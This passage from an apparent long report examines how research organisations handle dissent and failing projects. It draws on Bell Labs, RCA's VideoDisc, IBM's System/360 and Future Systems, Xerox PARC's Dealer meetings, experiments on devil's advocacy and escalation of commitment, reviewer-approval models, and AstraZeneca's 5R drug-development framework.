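The group also answered his complaint about method. It compared programs by scoring them automatically on the same recordings, and in 1986 the Pentagon's agency, by then called DARPA, adopted the same approach for competing research groups. Some researchers grumbled that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But small improvements added up over decades. By 2010, Liberman wrote, speech recognition had become workable in many applications without any major breakthrough.

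Bell Labs soon returned to speech recognition. Pierce left in 1971, and the Japanese researcher Fumitada Itakura restarted the work some years after the letter. According to Speech Technology's *James L. Flanagan, Recipient of the 2005 IEEE Medal of Honor*, Itakura had come for two years under an exchange with the telephone company NTT and worked on a system for booking airline tickets by voice. Rabiner explains in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model* that Bell Labs took up the statistical model behind IBM's approach only after three of its researchers attended lectures on it in 1980. Almost nobody outside IBM and Carnegie Mellon was using the model before then, so Bell Labs was not unusually late, and its researchers went on to improve the model and help make it standard. Pierce's decision probably set the lab back a few years, but it is impossible to say what its speech group would have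 discovered in that time.

### RCA's VideoDisc

At RCA, some people in the product divisions doubted the central laboratory's plan for a machine that would play films on a home television. RCA began planning it in the early 1960s, and its engineers tried several ways of storing the pictures, including magnetic tape and holograms on plastic film. The company chose a grooved disc, a little like a gramophone record, that a stylus read electrically. RCA launched the machine, which could not record, in 1981 and gave up on it in 1984, with losses usually put at about $580 million.

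The historian Margaret Graham began studying the VideoDisc project from inside RCA in 1976. Her book *RCA and the VideoDisc* (1986) traced the failure to competition among RCA's divisions and to the laboratory's interest in its own funding. Much of the laboratory's money came from licensing RCA's patents to other companies, so it had a reason to favour technology that RCA owned, even if that technology would be hard to manufacture or customers preferred something else.

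David Sarnoff, who ran RCA for decades, had made RCA's laboratory a division reporting directly to him, and every year he gave it the money it asked for. Later executives, many from Ford and IBM, were more interested in computers than in consumer electronics.

Technical staff in RCA's product divisions, who described their job as "turning pearls into necklaces", were eager to find fault with what the laboratory sent them. The laboratory also gave them little technical help, so they turned to the Japanese companies that licensed RCA's patents. Although the divisions had lost the argument inside the company, they were already selling the Japanese VHS video recorder. RCA's own marketing helped make it a great success in the United States, which left little room for the VideoDisc.

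About thirty years after her book, Graham thought she had paid too little attention to causes outside RCA. In the 1950s the Justice Department had attacked RCA's practice of making other manufacturers license its patents as a package. RCA agreed to stop requiring this of American firms and sold the packages to Japanese firms instead. The income supported the laboratory into the 1980s, but the licences helped build up RCA's competitors. Graham also suspects that lawyers encouraged RCA to buy unrelated businesses because expanding in electronics might have brought more antitrust trouble. She offers some of this only as suggestion, since many of the relevant papers are still classified or legally privileged.

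Her two explanations are connected. The antitrust settlement helps explain why the laboratory had its own money, and that money helps explain how it could keep favouring its own technology over what the divisions wanted. A better procedure for hearing the divisions' objections would not have changed the source of that money.

### Two arguments at IBM

Around 1960 IBM sold several lines of computers that could not run one another's programs. A customer who outgrew a small machine often had to rewrite all their programs for a larger one. Frederick Brooks was designing a new group of machines, the 8000 series, for the division that made IBM's larger computers. In early 1961 Bob Evans, whom senior management had brought in to review the plan, decided that IBM should drop the series. He wanted a single family of compatible computers, from small to large, for the whole company.

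Brooks fought Evans for about six months. As Brooks later told it, the two sides went before IBM's corporate management committee twice, and he won the first time and lost the second. IBM cancelled the 8000 series. Evans then astonished Brooks by asking him to lead development of the new computer family, and Brooks accepted.

IBM announced the family as System/360 in April 1964. It was enormously expensive and its operating system was late, an experience Brooks drew on for his book *The Mythical Man-Month*. But it sold extremely well and dominated the market for large computers for years. Brooks later said that Evans had been right.

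Evans was probably right to reject the 8000 series, although nobody knows how it would have sold. He was betting that one set of instructions could suit both a small machine and a large one at a reasonable price, and in 1961 IBM could find out only by designing the machines. It helped that engineers could give the smaller models simple circuits and use tiny internal programs to carry out the more complicated instructions.

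Putting Brooks in charge was risky, because a leader who doubts a plan may carry it out half-heartedly. But he knew the objections better than anyone. He had also been given two full hearings before losing to a rival who evidently still respected him, which must have made the job easier to accept.

In 1971 IBM began a project called Future Systems to replace the successors of System/360 with a radically different design. Programs would treat main memory and disk storage as a single space, so programmers would no longer have to move data between them. The hardware would also do much of the work that software normally did. Customers would have had trouble moving their old programs to it, and such a complicated machine might have been slow.

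John Sowa, a computer scientist at IBM, argued against the design in an internal memo in November 1974. He objected to its complexity and to the secrecy around it, complaining that the security rules stopped anyone from understanding the whole system. IBM had a formal system for registering objections, but an objector who can see only his own part of a design may not know that the parts will not work together.

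IBM ended the project in early 1975, about three months after Sowa's memo, but the timing is only weak evidence that the memo persuaded anyone. Other people at IBM had seen the same problems. According to later accounts, simulations also showed that the largest planned machine would run more slowly with its own new instructions than when imitating IBM's existing computers. Managers who had read those results already had a reason to end the project.

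The critics were right about Future Systems as a replacement for IBM's main computers, but several of its ideas survived. IBM used the single storage space in the System/38, a smaller business computer announced in 1978, and later in the successful AS/400.

### Power, tests and delay

| Bet | Who held the power | Was there a cheap test? | How long did correction take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chips at Bell Labs | Morton, who distrusted large chips | Yes, counting the good chips on a wafer | About ten years |
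| Stopping speech recognition at Bell Labs | Pierce, who distrusted the field | Not until researchers shared recordings and a scoring method | A few years |
| RCA's VideoDisc | The central laboratory and top executives | Partly: a trial production run could test manufacture but not demand | About twenty years, ending in failure on the market |
| IBM's System/360 | A committee above both sides | Not for the main question | None needed; the argument took about six months |
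| IBM's Future Systems | Senior management | Yes, simulation | About four years |

Labs did not always correct their mistakes quickly, even when testing for them was easy. Engineers in the 1960s could see that defects clustered, but Morton was still planning for small chips in 1971. Someone has to run the test, and someone with authority has to care about the result. IBM could presumably have simulated Future Systems well before its fourth year, but a manager whose project has the company's backing has little reason to look for results that might end it.

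It may matter more whether the person deciding is also one of the people arguing. Morton and Pierce could each act on their own opinion of a technical question. Brooks and Evans had to convince a committee that controlled both of their budgets, and Evans got a second hearing after losing the first. The comparison is not quite fair, because the IBM dispute was about a product plan, which a management committee can judge better than the physics of silicon.

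Outside pressure also affected the timing. Bell Labs could keep its small chips for years because the Bell System bought them. Customers settled the question for RCA, as they later did for Intel when it gave up memory chips. But a lab that wrongly stops a line of research may get no such warning, because it has no product that can fail. IBM's success showed that Pierce had been too pessimistic, but his letter might still look like good judgement if nobody else had tried.

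Five cases are too few to separate these influences. In the System/360 dispute, IBM had strong competitors and a committee above both sides. The critic also turned out to be wrong, which would make any handling of the dispute look good.

### Why remembered critics are usually right

These cases are not a random sample. When historians write about a company's failures, they look for someone who saw them coming and usually find one, but hardly anyone searches the files of a successful project for engineers who said it would fail.

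If historians record critics who were right more often than critics who were wrong, their accounts can badly distort how often critics were right. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that lab leaders overrule 100 critics and 20 of them turn out to be right. If historians record 15 of those 20 but only 4 of the 80 who were wrong, the critic will be right in 15 of the 19 accounts, or 79 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

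Sowa's memo is easy to find today because he put it on his own website. Engineers who had warned against System/360 had much less reason to publish theirs. Brooks was also wrong about System/360, but his criticism is well documented, largely because he went on to lead the project and write a famous book.

Company histories have the opposite bias, toward leaders who ignored doubters and were proved right, as in Joyce's praise for Bolton's choice of nylon. Such stories often omit the doubters' names and arguments, so it is hard to tell whether the doubters had a good case and were unlucky.

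Knowing the outcome also makes it hard to judge the original decision fairly. Morton's warning was a reasonable inference before anyone knew that defects clustered, even though it looks foolish now that a chip can hold a billion transistors. He deserves more blame for what he continued to believe after the clustering was known. Pierce was right that speech researchers had no good way to measure progress, but wrong to conclude that they should stop.

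So a research director cannot use these cases to estimate how likely her own critics are to be right, and they give her no reason to let critics win more often. They are better evidence of how mistakes survive. In Morton's case, a leader with a fine record held on to an assumption after the evidence had changed. In RCA's, a laboratory with its own income pressed on without the people who had to make its product. It matters less for this purpose that the cases were chosen because they ended badly, although the same habits may be just as common in labs whose bets paid off.

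Graham finished her research at RCA before the VideoDisc went on sale, when the project was late but nobody expected it to fail completely. The people she interviewed therefore could not yet adjust their memories to fit the outcome. A lab could get similar evidence by recording every serious objection its leaders overrule, with the reasons on both sides, and checking the whole list ten years later.

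## Which procedures bring disagreement into the decision?

IBM had a regular procedure for sending disputes up to the executives who controlled funding. Frederick Brooks and Bob Evans were able to argue about the 8000 series in front of them this way, but the procedure slowed down much other work. At Xerox PARC, researchers mostly argued with one another at a compulsory weekly meeting. These meetings helped produce some of the best computing research of the 1970s but had little influence on what Xerox did with it.

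### IBM's right to refuse

Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM from 1956 to 1971, called his system contention management. As he described it in his memoir, *Father, Son & Co.* (1990), line managers ran the divisions and a corporate staff of specialists checked their plans. A division needed the staff's agreement, known as concurrence, before its plan was final. Staff who concurred shared the blame if the plan failed, which gave them a reason to read it carefully. If they refused and could not settle the matter with the division, a small committee of top executives had to decide.

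The system made it somebody's job to object, and taking a dispute to a boss's superior was the routine next step. It also prevented division heads from quietly ignoring objections they disliked.

Louis Gerstner, an outsider who became IBM's chief executive in 1993, complained in *Who Says Elephants Can't Dance?* (Gerstner 2002) that by the early 1990s the company's checks and approvals had slowed decisions to a crawl. He understood a joke that was going around the company: "Products aren't launched at IBM. They escape." IBM was then announcing new mainframes every four or five years, and under him the interval fell to about 18 months.

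An eWeek review of Gerstner's memoir describes the "nonconcur" of the old IBM as a way for a manager to veto an order from a superior. Watson's idea had been to let managers force a decision, but the nonconcur had become a right to prevent one. Gerstner also complained that units that disagreed with a plan kept working on their own versions, so IBM paid for the same work more than once.

Shared blame may explain part of the change. A manager who agrees to a plan that fails will be blamed, while nobody sees the success he prevents by blocking a good plan, so refusing is safer. But Gerstner had good reason to describe the old IBM as badly run, and fewer approvals were not the only reason for the faster schedule, since IBM also moved its mainframes to a cheaper kind of chip in the same years.

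Secrecy could also weaken the right to refuse, as it did in Future Systems. IBM sometimes bypassed its own procedure, too. In 1980 it let a small group in Florida develop a personal computer outside the usual approvals, and the machine went on sale a year later. Robert Taylor, who was then running a laboratory at PARC, recalled in an oral history for the Computer History Museum (2013) that he could hardly believe IBM had allowed it. IBM's managers had not interfered with the group's budget or told it what to do.

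### Tuesday mornings at PARC

Taylor joined PARC when it opened in 1970. At the Pentagon's ARPA, he had funded much of America's best computing research, and he hired many of those researchers for PARC. Nobody assigned them projects. Someone would start work on an idea and try to talk colleagues into joining. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), they called this "Tom Sawyering", after the boy in Mark Twain's novel who gets his friends to paint a fence for him.

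The Computer Science Laboratory at Xerox PARC met every Tuesday at eleven, and this was the only event its members had to attend. A speaker talked about his work for about an hour, and then the others criticized it. The meeting was called Dealer because the speaker set the rules of the discussion, as a card dealer names the game. A caption in the Computer History Museum's *The PARC Computer Science Laboratory (CSL)* describes the feedback as "frank and sometimes brutal". The room was full of beanbags, which were apparently there to stop people from leaping up to denounce each other, according to *The Xerox Parc/ARPA version of the intellectual Turing test*, an online essay.

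Alan Kay, who led another group at PARC, thinks the story is exaggerated. In a reply quoted with that essay, he says Dealer was mainly a way for brilliant people with "lone wolf" tendencies to plan and coordinate without a layer of managers. In his account, it was not an ordeal, and it did not teach anyone to argue, because most of them had already learned to at the universities ARPA funded. If he is right, another lab could copy the meeting and get its brutality without its benefits.

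Taylor divided disagreements into two classes, as he explained to the journalist Michael Hiltzik in 1998. In a Class One disagreement, neither person can describe the other's view in a way the other accepts, while in a Class Two disagreement, both can. Taylor tried to turn every Class One disagreement into a Class Two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Bob Taylor assembled the team that invented personal computing* (2017). This stops people from wasting time attacking views nobody holds, though it does not show who is right.

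PARC's researchers usually built something to find out who was right. Larry Tesler thought the mouse was a bad idea and that keys were a better way to move around a screen. He brought in people off the street who had never seen a computer, taught them to edit text with the keys, and gave them an hour to practice. Then he showed them the mouse, expecting them to dislike it. Within a few minutes they had stopped using the keys, and Tesler changed his mind. In another case, one group linked a cluster of minicomputers that each did a different office job, while Kay's and Taylor's groups backed the Alto, a small computer for each person. PARC let both projects go ahead and shut down the cluster once Altos had spread through the building.

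Kay, whose group Taylor called the "lunatic fringe", was surprised by how much PARC's strong personalities put up with from each other. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Butler Lampson* (2006), Kay tells Lampson, who helped design the Alto, that many other institutions would have crushed a group like his. At PARC, people from the other laboratories helped his group.

John Warnock, who joined PARC in 1978, said that in design sessions personalities sometimes came across more strongly than the technical content. He found it easier to work by email.

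Colleagues were also poor judges of ideas that few of them cared about. Alvy Ray Smith made pictures on PARC's pioneering colour graphics system in a room that people walked through to get elsewhere, and some never stopped to look. PARC did not renew his contract when it ran out after six months. He later helped found the film studio Pixar.

On some questions nearly everyone agreed. Most of PARC's programmers liked editing programs with "modes", in which the same key did different things depending on the last command. Tesler watched a newly hired secretary struggle with one of these programs and argued for something simpler. He got glares, and almost nobody except Kay supported him. Customers eventually settled the argument in his favour. After later meeting some Apple engineers, Tesler told Taylor that PARC did not have all the smart people. Taylor told him to hire them, and Tesler says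 this was when he decided to leave.

### Between PARC and Xerox

Dealer could not help with decisions that Xerox's managers made elsewhere. PARC sometimes did persuade them, and it is worth looking at how.

When PARC opened, its researchers wanted a PDP-10, a computer made by Digital Equipment Corporation. Xerox had just bought a rival manufacturer, and George Pake, the physicist in charge of PARC, insisted that they use that company's Sigma 7. Taylor suggested that the Sigma's designers come and defend it to Pake. By Taylor's account, his researchers knew the machine better than its designers did and easily out-argued them, and Pake gave in. Lampson remembers a calmer argument, in which management wanted a financial justification and the researchers drew up a table that included the huge cost of recreating all the software that already ran on the PDP-10. To avoid buying from a competitor,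 they built their own copy of the machine.

In 1974 a Xerox committee was about to choose a technology for computer printers. Jack Goldman, the head of research, thought it was leaning away from the laser printer that PARC had developed. Two nights before the meeting, he sent the vice presidents for planning and marketing to California. They saw the printer working and returned in time, and the committee chose lasers. According to IEEE Spectrum, profits from the laser printer more than repaid what Xerox spent on PARC in its first ten years.

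PARC failed to persuade Xerox to sell the Alto. By 1976 about 200 were in use, and the researchers proposed a commercial version, which Xerox turned down on 18 August 1976. The next year PARC put on an elaborate demonstration for Xerox's senior managers in Florida, with rehearsals on a Hollywood sound stage. Goldman said it went over very well but that the company still could not bring the machines to market. Taylor, whom Pake had not invited, got in through a side door. He said that when people could try the machines in the afternoon, the executives stood against the wall while their wives sat down and used them. He thought the men looked down on typing as secretaries' work.

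In the successful cases, someone with authority went through the technical argument or saw the machine work shortly before making a particular decision. The Florida show came a year after the refusal and did not seem to lead to any decision. Xerox also had few people who could have used what they saw. In *Bob Taylor*, an interview about his later job at Digital, Taylor guessed that Xerox had about 200 product engineers with computer training and that Digital had about 7,000.

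Taylor made matters worse. Kay said Taylor was good at managing down but not up, and was as aggressive as possible towards his superiors. William Spencer, who took over PARC in the early 1980s, admired how Taylor ran his own lab but concluded that his constant fights on its behalf had made the rest of PARC dysfunctional.

Xerox had a rule that an employee with a serious disagreement could appeal to the level above his boss. In 1983 Taylor used it against Spencer, though he says he did so only to give Spencer a hard time and knew it would not work. The two men flew to headquarters and put their cases to an assistant of the chief executive. Taylor left that September. He says he resigned, while Lampson, in the interview *Butler Lampson*, says Xerox fired him. The appeal came years too late, and the assistant could hardly have settled their underlying dispute over how much of PARC's money should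 go to computing.

### Appointed critics and real ones

Dealer depended on people who really disagreed. A lab without many of them can appoint a devil's advocate.

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan tested this in 1986, in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*. They gave groups of business students a company's problem to solve and divided the groups among three procedures:

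- In devil's advocacy, half of the group wrote a recommendation and the other half criticised it without offering an alternative. The authors of the recommendation revised it until the critics accepted it.
- In dialectical inquiry, half of the group wrote a recommendation and the other half wrote a rival one based on opposite assumptions. They argued until they agreed on which assumptions to keep.
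- In the consensus groups, everyone talked until they agreed.

Judges rated the recommendations of groups that used either kind of argument above those of the consensus groups. They also rated these groups' assumptions higher, especially after dialectical inquiry. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept the decision and work together again. Lower acceptance after argument is a serious drawback for a lab, where researchers may have to spend years carrying out the decision. The judges were rating written answers to a classroom case, and nobody could find out which recommendations would have worked.

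Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared appointed critics with sincere ones in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). In some groups, one member argued against the majority and appeared to mean it. In others, the experimenters openly asked him to play devil's advocate. The other members came up with more original ideas when the dissenter seemed sincere. With a devil's advocate, they tended to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

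In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues varied what the group knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter still did better, even when the group knew that the advocate believed what he was saying. This suggests that the advocate's disadvantage is not simply that people do not take the role seriously. A research director who knows that someone doubts the lab's bet should probably not introduce him as a devil's advocate, because that would turn a real objection into a performance.

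The two sets of results are compatible because Schweiger's group compared appointed critics with no critics, while Nemeth's compared them with sincere ones. An appointed critic therefore seems better than none but worse than a sincere one. But sincere critics run a risk that appointed ones do not, since managers in Burris's experiments gave them lower ratings for objecting. All of these experiments used people who had little at stake and would soon part.

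### How many people should have to say yes?

Whether a critic's opinion affects the decision depends on who has to approve the project. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two arrangements in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In what they called a polyarchy, a project needs only one approval, so if one reviewer rejects it, another can still accept it.

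Suppose each of two reviewers approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and they make mistakes independently. If both must approve, a good project passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If one approval is enough, a project fails only when both reject it, so a good one passes with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

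Suppose a lab has 100 proposals and 10 are good. The table also includes a simplified version of IBM's system, in which a third, equally good reviewer decides when the first two disagree.

| Rule | Good projects approved (of 10) | Bad projects approved (of 90) | Share of approved projects that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8.0 | 27.0 | 23% |
| Both must approve | 6.4 | 8.1 | 44% |
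| Either can approve | 9.6 | 45.9 | 17% |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 9.0 | 19.4 | 32% |
| The second reviewer copies the first | 8.0 | 27.0 | 23% |

Which two-reviewer rule is better depends on how much a good project earns relative to what a bad one loses. Suppose a bad project loses $1 million. If a good one earns $3 million, requiring both reviewers to approve makes about $11 million in total, while letting either approve loses about $17 million. If a good one earns $20 million, requiring both makes about $120 million, while letting either approve makes about $146 million. The two rules do equally well when a good project earns about 12 times what a bad one loses.

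It makes sense to let many people start cheap experiments but require more agreement before an expensive commitment. Xerox and PARC did roughly this with the Alto. Lampson and his colleague Chuck Thacker started it partly with money from Kay's budget in another laboratory, but selling it would have needed approval from headquarters. Xerox's own copier existed because its inventor got a similar second chance from another backer after Kodak turned him down. The arrangement works badly, though, if senior reviewers cannot tell good projects from bad. Funding several rival approaches at once, known as parallel paths, extends the idea of a second chance.

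The simplified IBM rule approves more good projects and fewer bad ones than a single reviewer does. But the first two reviewers disagree about 41 of the 100 proposals, and somebody senior has to hear each of those cases. Requiring more approvals causes more disputes. If ten units must all agree, and each wrongly refuses a good plan one time in twenty, only about 60 per cent of good plans get through without an objection.

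The last row of the table matters most for a lab full of people who agree. If the second reviewer always copies the first, both approve the same 8 good and 27 bad projects, so requiring two approvals gives the same result as requiring one. A third reviewer would not help either, because the first two never disagree.

If the second reviewer copies the first half the time, and both must approve, about 18 bad projects get through instead of 8. She may copy to please the first reviewer, like the yes men in Prendergast's model, or she may honestly reach the same opinion because both learned from the same teachers and experiments. Collecting each reviewer's opinion before she sees the other's prevents only the copying done to please.

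### A subordinate who needs convincing

A doubter who has to carry out a decision can affect it without reviewing it. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar, 2009) models a boss who chooses a project and a subordinate who does the work. Each has a favourite project, and the boss has evidence that the subordinate may not have. A subordinate who shares her preference will work hard on her favourite even when the evidence is against it. If he prefers a different project, she has to worry about how hard he will work, which gives her a reason to follow the evidence.

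In a simpler example with made-up numbers, a lab must choose between methods A and B. Only one can work, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The director sees test results that point to the right method 80 per cent of the time, but the researcher does not see them. A was the director's idea, so a success with A is worth 3 to her and a success with B is worth 1. To the researcher, a success is worth 1 with the method he likes and 0.4 with the other.

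The chance of success is the chance that the method can work multiplied by the researcher's effort, which runs from 0 to 1. Effort tires him, which lowers his payoff by half the square of the effort. He therefore does best when his effort equals the chance he gives the method of working multiplied by what success is worth to him.

Suppose first that the researcher likes A. The director will choose A whatever the tests show, so he learns nothing from her choice. He gives A a 50 per cent chance and works at 0.5. When the tests favour B, A succeeds only 10 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.5), which is worth 0.30 to her. If she switched to B, he would realise that the tests favoured it, but would work at only 0.32 (0.8 × 0.4). B would then succeed about 26 per cent of the time, which is worth only 0.26 to her, so she stays with A.

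Now suppose he likes B. When the tests favour B, he will work on it with an effort of 0.8, and it will succeed 64 per cent of the time, worth 0.64 to her. If she insisted on A instead, his effort would be 0.32, and A would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, worth 0.19 to her. So she follows the tests. This also makes her more believable, because when she chooses A, he knows that the tests must favour it.

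| Tests favour | Researcher likes A | Researcher likes B |
|---|---|---|
| A | She chooses A; 40% succeed | She chooses A; 26% succeed |
| B | She chooses A; 10% succeed | She chooses B; 64% succeed |
| Average | 25% | 45% |

In the row where the tests favour A, the director is right to choose A, but the doubter works less hard on it than a believer would, and the chance of success falls from 40 to 26 per cent. If the tests were no better than tossing a coin, she would choose A with either researcher, and the lab would succeed 25 per cent of the time with the believer and only 10 per cent with the doubter. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar likewise find that dissent is most useful when there is good information to act on. A lab may not have such information in the early years of a core bet.

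The director would still rather have the believer. Averaged over both kinds of test result, the believer is worth 0.75 to her and the doubter 0.70, even though the company succeeds nearly twice as often with the doubter. Van den Steen described the same preference for like-minded staff, and it is a reason for someone above the director to have a say in whom she hires. The doubter also has influence only while she needs him. If she can give the work to someone else, she can ignore the tests again.

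### Unhappy either way

Gans argues in *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* that an established firm often cannot avoid the cost of disagreement by hiring someone who agrees. He models a new technology that would help some parts of a firm and hurt others. Whatever the firm decides, the people who disagree make the decision more costly. The losers resist if the firm adopts the technology, and the people who wanted it are aggrieved if the firm does not.

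Gans concludes that disagreement can even make a firm more likely to adopt a new technology, depending on how much harm each side can do. Suppose a new product would add $10 million to profits, but resistance from the old divisions would cost $12 million. Adopting it would lose the firm $2 million, but rejecting it would lose $5 million if the people who developed it then lost heart or left. For the same reason, a firm might adopt a poor technology because its supporters would cause more trouble than its opponents.

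Xerox seems to have lost researchers partly because it rejected the Alto in 1976. Kay, Tesler, Lampson, Thacker and many others left PARC between 1980 and 1984, some for Apple and Digital. Several said they were frustrated to see other companies selling what they had already built. But the decision did not cause all the departures. Many of those who left had joined straight from graduate school and had been there for ten years, and rival firms had only recently begun to offer similar work. Xerox's managers could hardly have estimated these losses when they made the decision.

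The copier business could resist at once, while researchers far from headquarters could do little to make trouble except leave, which took years. A company that counts only the objections it hears during a decision will therefore tend to underestimate what it loses by saying no. IBM's procedure had the same gap, at least as Watson described it. It began with a plan someone had proposed, so it gave little help to people who objected that there was no plan.

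## How do companies decide to stop a failing line of research?

Approval procedures like IBM's deal with new proposals. A project that is already running has staff, a budget and a manager who once promised that it would work, and it usually continues unless somebody proposes ending it. The people who know enough to propose that often have the most to lose if it ends. RCA kept its VideoDisc going for about twenty years and stopped only after it sold poorly.

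The drug makers AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly changed their early testing so that bad drugs would fail sooner. Intel had almost stopped making memory chips before its senior managers decided to stop.

### Staw's experiment

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing project because of what has already gone into it. Barry Staw, who studied behaviour in organisations, ran the classic test of the idea in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to play an executive at a fictional company with falling earnings. Half chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for research and development. The other half learned that someone else had already chosen.

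The scenario then moved forward five years. Staw told some students that the chosen division had recovered while the other had declined further, and told the rest the reverse. All the students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

In an experiment by Staw, students who had chosen which company division to fund later gave that division 64.8 per cent of the new money (about $13 million) if it had done badly, but only 46.0 per cent if it had done well, according to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993). Students who had not made the first choice gave the division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million either way. Staw thought the first group were trying to prove themselves right.

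Staw showed only that people treated the same bad news differently when the earlier choice had been theirs. He did not show that anyone made a mistake. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the students had too little information to work out which division would earn more from the money, and one could make a sensible case for either. For example, a division in trouble may need the money more.

Even that finding has proved unreliable. Armstrong and colleagues changed Staw's case from research to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students, all of whom had made the first choice. On average, the students put 54 per cent of the money into their original choice after bad results and 55 per cent after good ones. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) used Staw's own materials, translated into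 Polish, with another 365 people. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. But the study left out a step in which Staw's students wrote down reasons for their first choice, and writing those reasons may have made the students more attached to it.

Other attempts to reproduce Staw's result have given it more support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran a version under the usual rules of experimental economics. People reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had chosen the investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support. Escalation probably does happen, but less reliably than its fame suggests, and a manager who keeps funding a struggling project isn't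 necessarily an example of it.

Four German experiments may be more useful to a lab than Staw's original experiment. In *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012), people could look for more information before reinvesting. Those responsible for the failing choice looked for evidence on both sides as fairly as everyone else did. But they rated the evidence for reinvesting more favourably, which partly explained why they put in more money. A research director who sincerely asks to see all the bad news may therefore still interpret it too favourably.

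### When persistence makes sense

A lab should decide whether to continue a line of research based on what it has learned, not what it has already spent. But a long-term bet can go badly for years without anyone learning much from it.

Suppose an idea costs $5 million a year to pursue and a success would be worth $100 million. A sound idea has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, and an unsound one never succeeds. The director initially thinks the idea is equally likely to be sound or unsound. After three years without success, she should put the chance that it is sound at 34 per cent. Another year then has a 6.8 per cent chance of success (0.34 × 0.2), which is worth $6.8 million, so she should pay for it. After five years without success, her estimate falls just below 25 per cent. Another year is then worth about $4.9 million, which is less than it costs, so she should stop.

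A colleague who started out 80 per cent sure would, by the same reasoning, continue for twelve years. His last seven years look like escalation to her, but he is being as rational as she is. They disagreed about the science at the start and have seen too little evidence since then to agree.

Failed years count more heavily against an idea that should succeed quickly. If a sound idea should have a 60 per cent chance of success each year instead of 20, three failed years would cut the director's estimate that the idea is sound from 50 per cent to 6. One way to tell escalation from patience is therefore to compare what she expected at the start with what she says now. If she promised quick results and, after three bad years, explains that such work is always slow, she may be changing the test to save the project, or she may have learned something about how hard the problem is. A written record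 of her original forecast makes it much easier to tell which.

Stopping too early is also a mistake, but a less visible one. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting too long affects a manager's next decision differently from giving up too soon.

### Why drug teams keep going

The best figures on stopping research come from drug companies, because every drug passes through much the same stages and most drugs fail. After choosing a molecule, a company tests it in animals and then in people. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials test whether the drug helps patients, and Phase III trials are much larger.

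A team that quickly finds out that its drug is useless loses its project, even though the finding saves the company a lot of money. If the team instead gets the drug into the next stage, it wins a bigger budget and a visible success, and it may have moved on if the drug fails three years later.

Suppose a company has ten candidate drugs, only one of which works, and a Phase II trial costs $40 million. Running that trial for all ten would cost $400 million. An early test at $5 million a drug might catch six of the nine that don't work, so that only four go into Phase II. The total would then be $210 million (10 × 5 + 4 × 40). But if the company judges its teams by how many drugs they have in trials, the early test will make them appear to have done less than half as well.

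AstraZeneca judged its teams this way. Its own researchers reviewed its drug projects from 2005 to 2010 and published the results in 2014. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that the company got unusually many drugs through Phase I and then lost unusually many in Phase II. Teams were supposed to develop back-up molecules in case the first one failed, but they often made only trivial changes to the original. One project's seven back-ups all failed because of the same toxic effect in early tests. Menelas Pangalos, who joined in 2010 and later ran research there, recalls in IDEA Collider's *Innovation & Asymmetric Learning in Pharma* that AstraZeneca was one of the most productive companies in the industry by number of candidates.

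Many teams had doubts about their own drugs. A drug is meant to help with a disease by changing a target, usually a protein in the body. Krol writes that in Phase IIb, the later part of Phase II, more than 40 per cent of teams reported low confidence in their target. In 40 per cent of the projects that ended because the drug did not work, the team said it had lacked clear evidence linking the target to the disease, or a good animal model for testing. Some of this may be hindsight, because it is easy to remember having doubted a drug that failed, but the teams had still gone ahead without that evidence.

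### AstraZeneca's five questions

In 2011 AstraZeneca began to reorganise its research around what it called the 5R framework. Each R stands for something a team has to get right:

- The target: does good evidence connect it to the disease?
- The tissue: does enough of the drug reach the right part of the body and act there?
- Safety: is the helpful dose well below the harmful one?
- The patient: which people are most likely to benefit?
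- Commercial potential: would the drug be enough of an improvement for anyone to pay for it?

The company added a sixth, the right culture, meaning one that rewarded "truth seeking" over volume. It also cut the number of early projects.

The questions meant that a sceptic didn't have to prove a drug would fail in Phase III, which nobody can do in advance. The sceptic only had to point out missing evidence, for example that a team hadn't shown its drug reached the lungs. The team could then gather that evidence, or the company could stop the project.

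The share of AstraZeneca's candidates that succeeded from selection to the end of Phase III rose from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016. Over the same period the industry average fell from 6 to 4 per cent, according to an Endpoints News article about Pangalos's departure.

The rise from 4 to 19 per cent looks enormous partly because success rates multiply. A candidate has to get through animal tests and then three phases of clinical trials. If each of these four stages had the same success rate, an overall rate of 4 per cent would mean about 45 per cent at each stage, and 19 per cent would mean about 66 per cent. That is still a big improvement, but a less dramatic one than the overall rates suggest.

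A success rate can also rise without producing more medicines. A hundred candidates at 4 per cent would give four drugs, and twenty at 19 per cent would give about the same number. The company would save a great deal of money, which was a large part of the aim, but patients would be no better off. A research head can also raise the rate by picking easier problems. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) noted that AstraZeneca's figures covered well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, and suggested that novel biology would be a better test.

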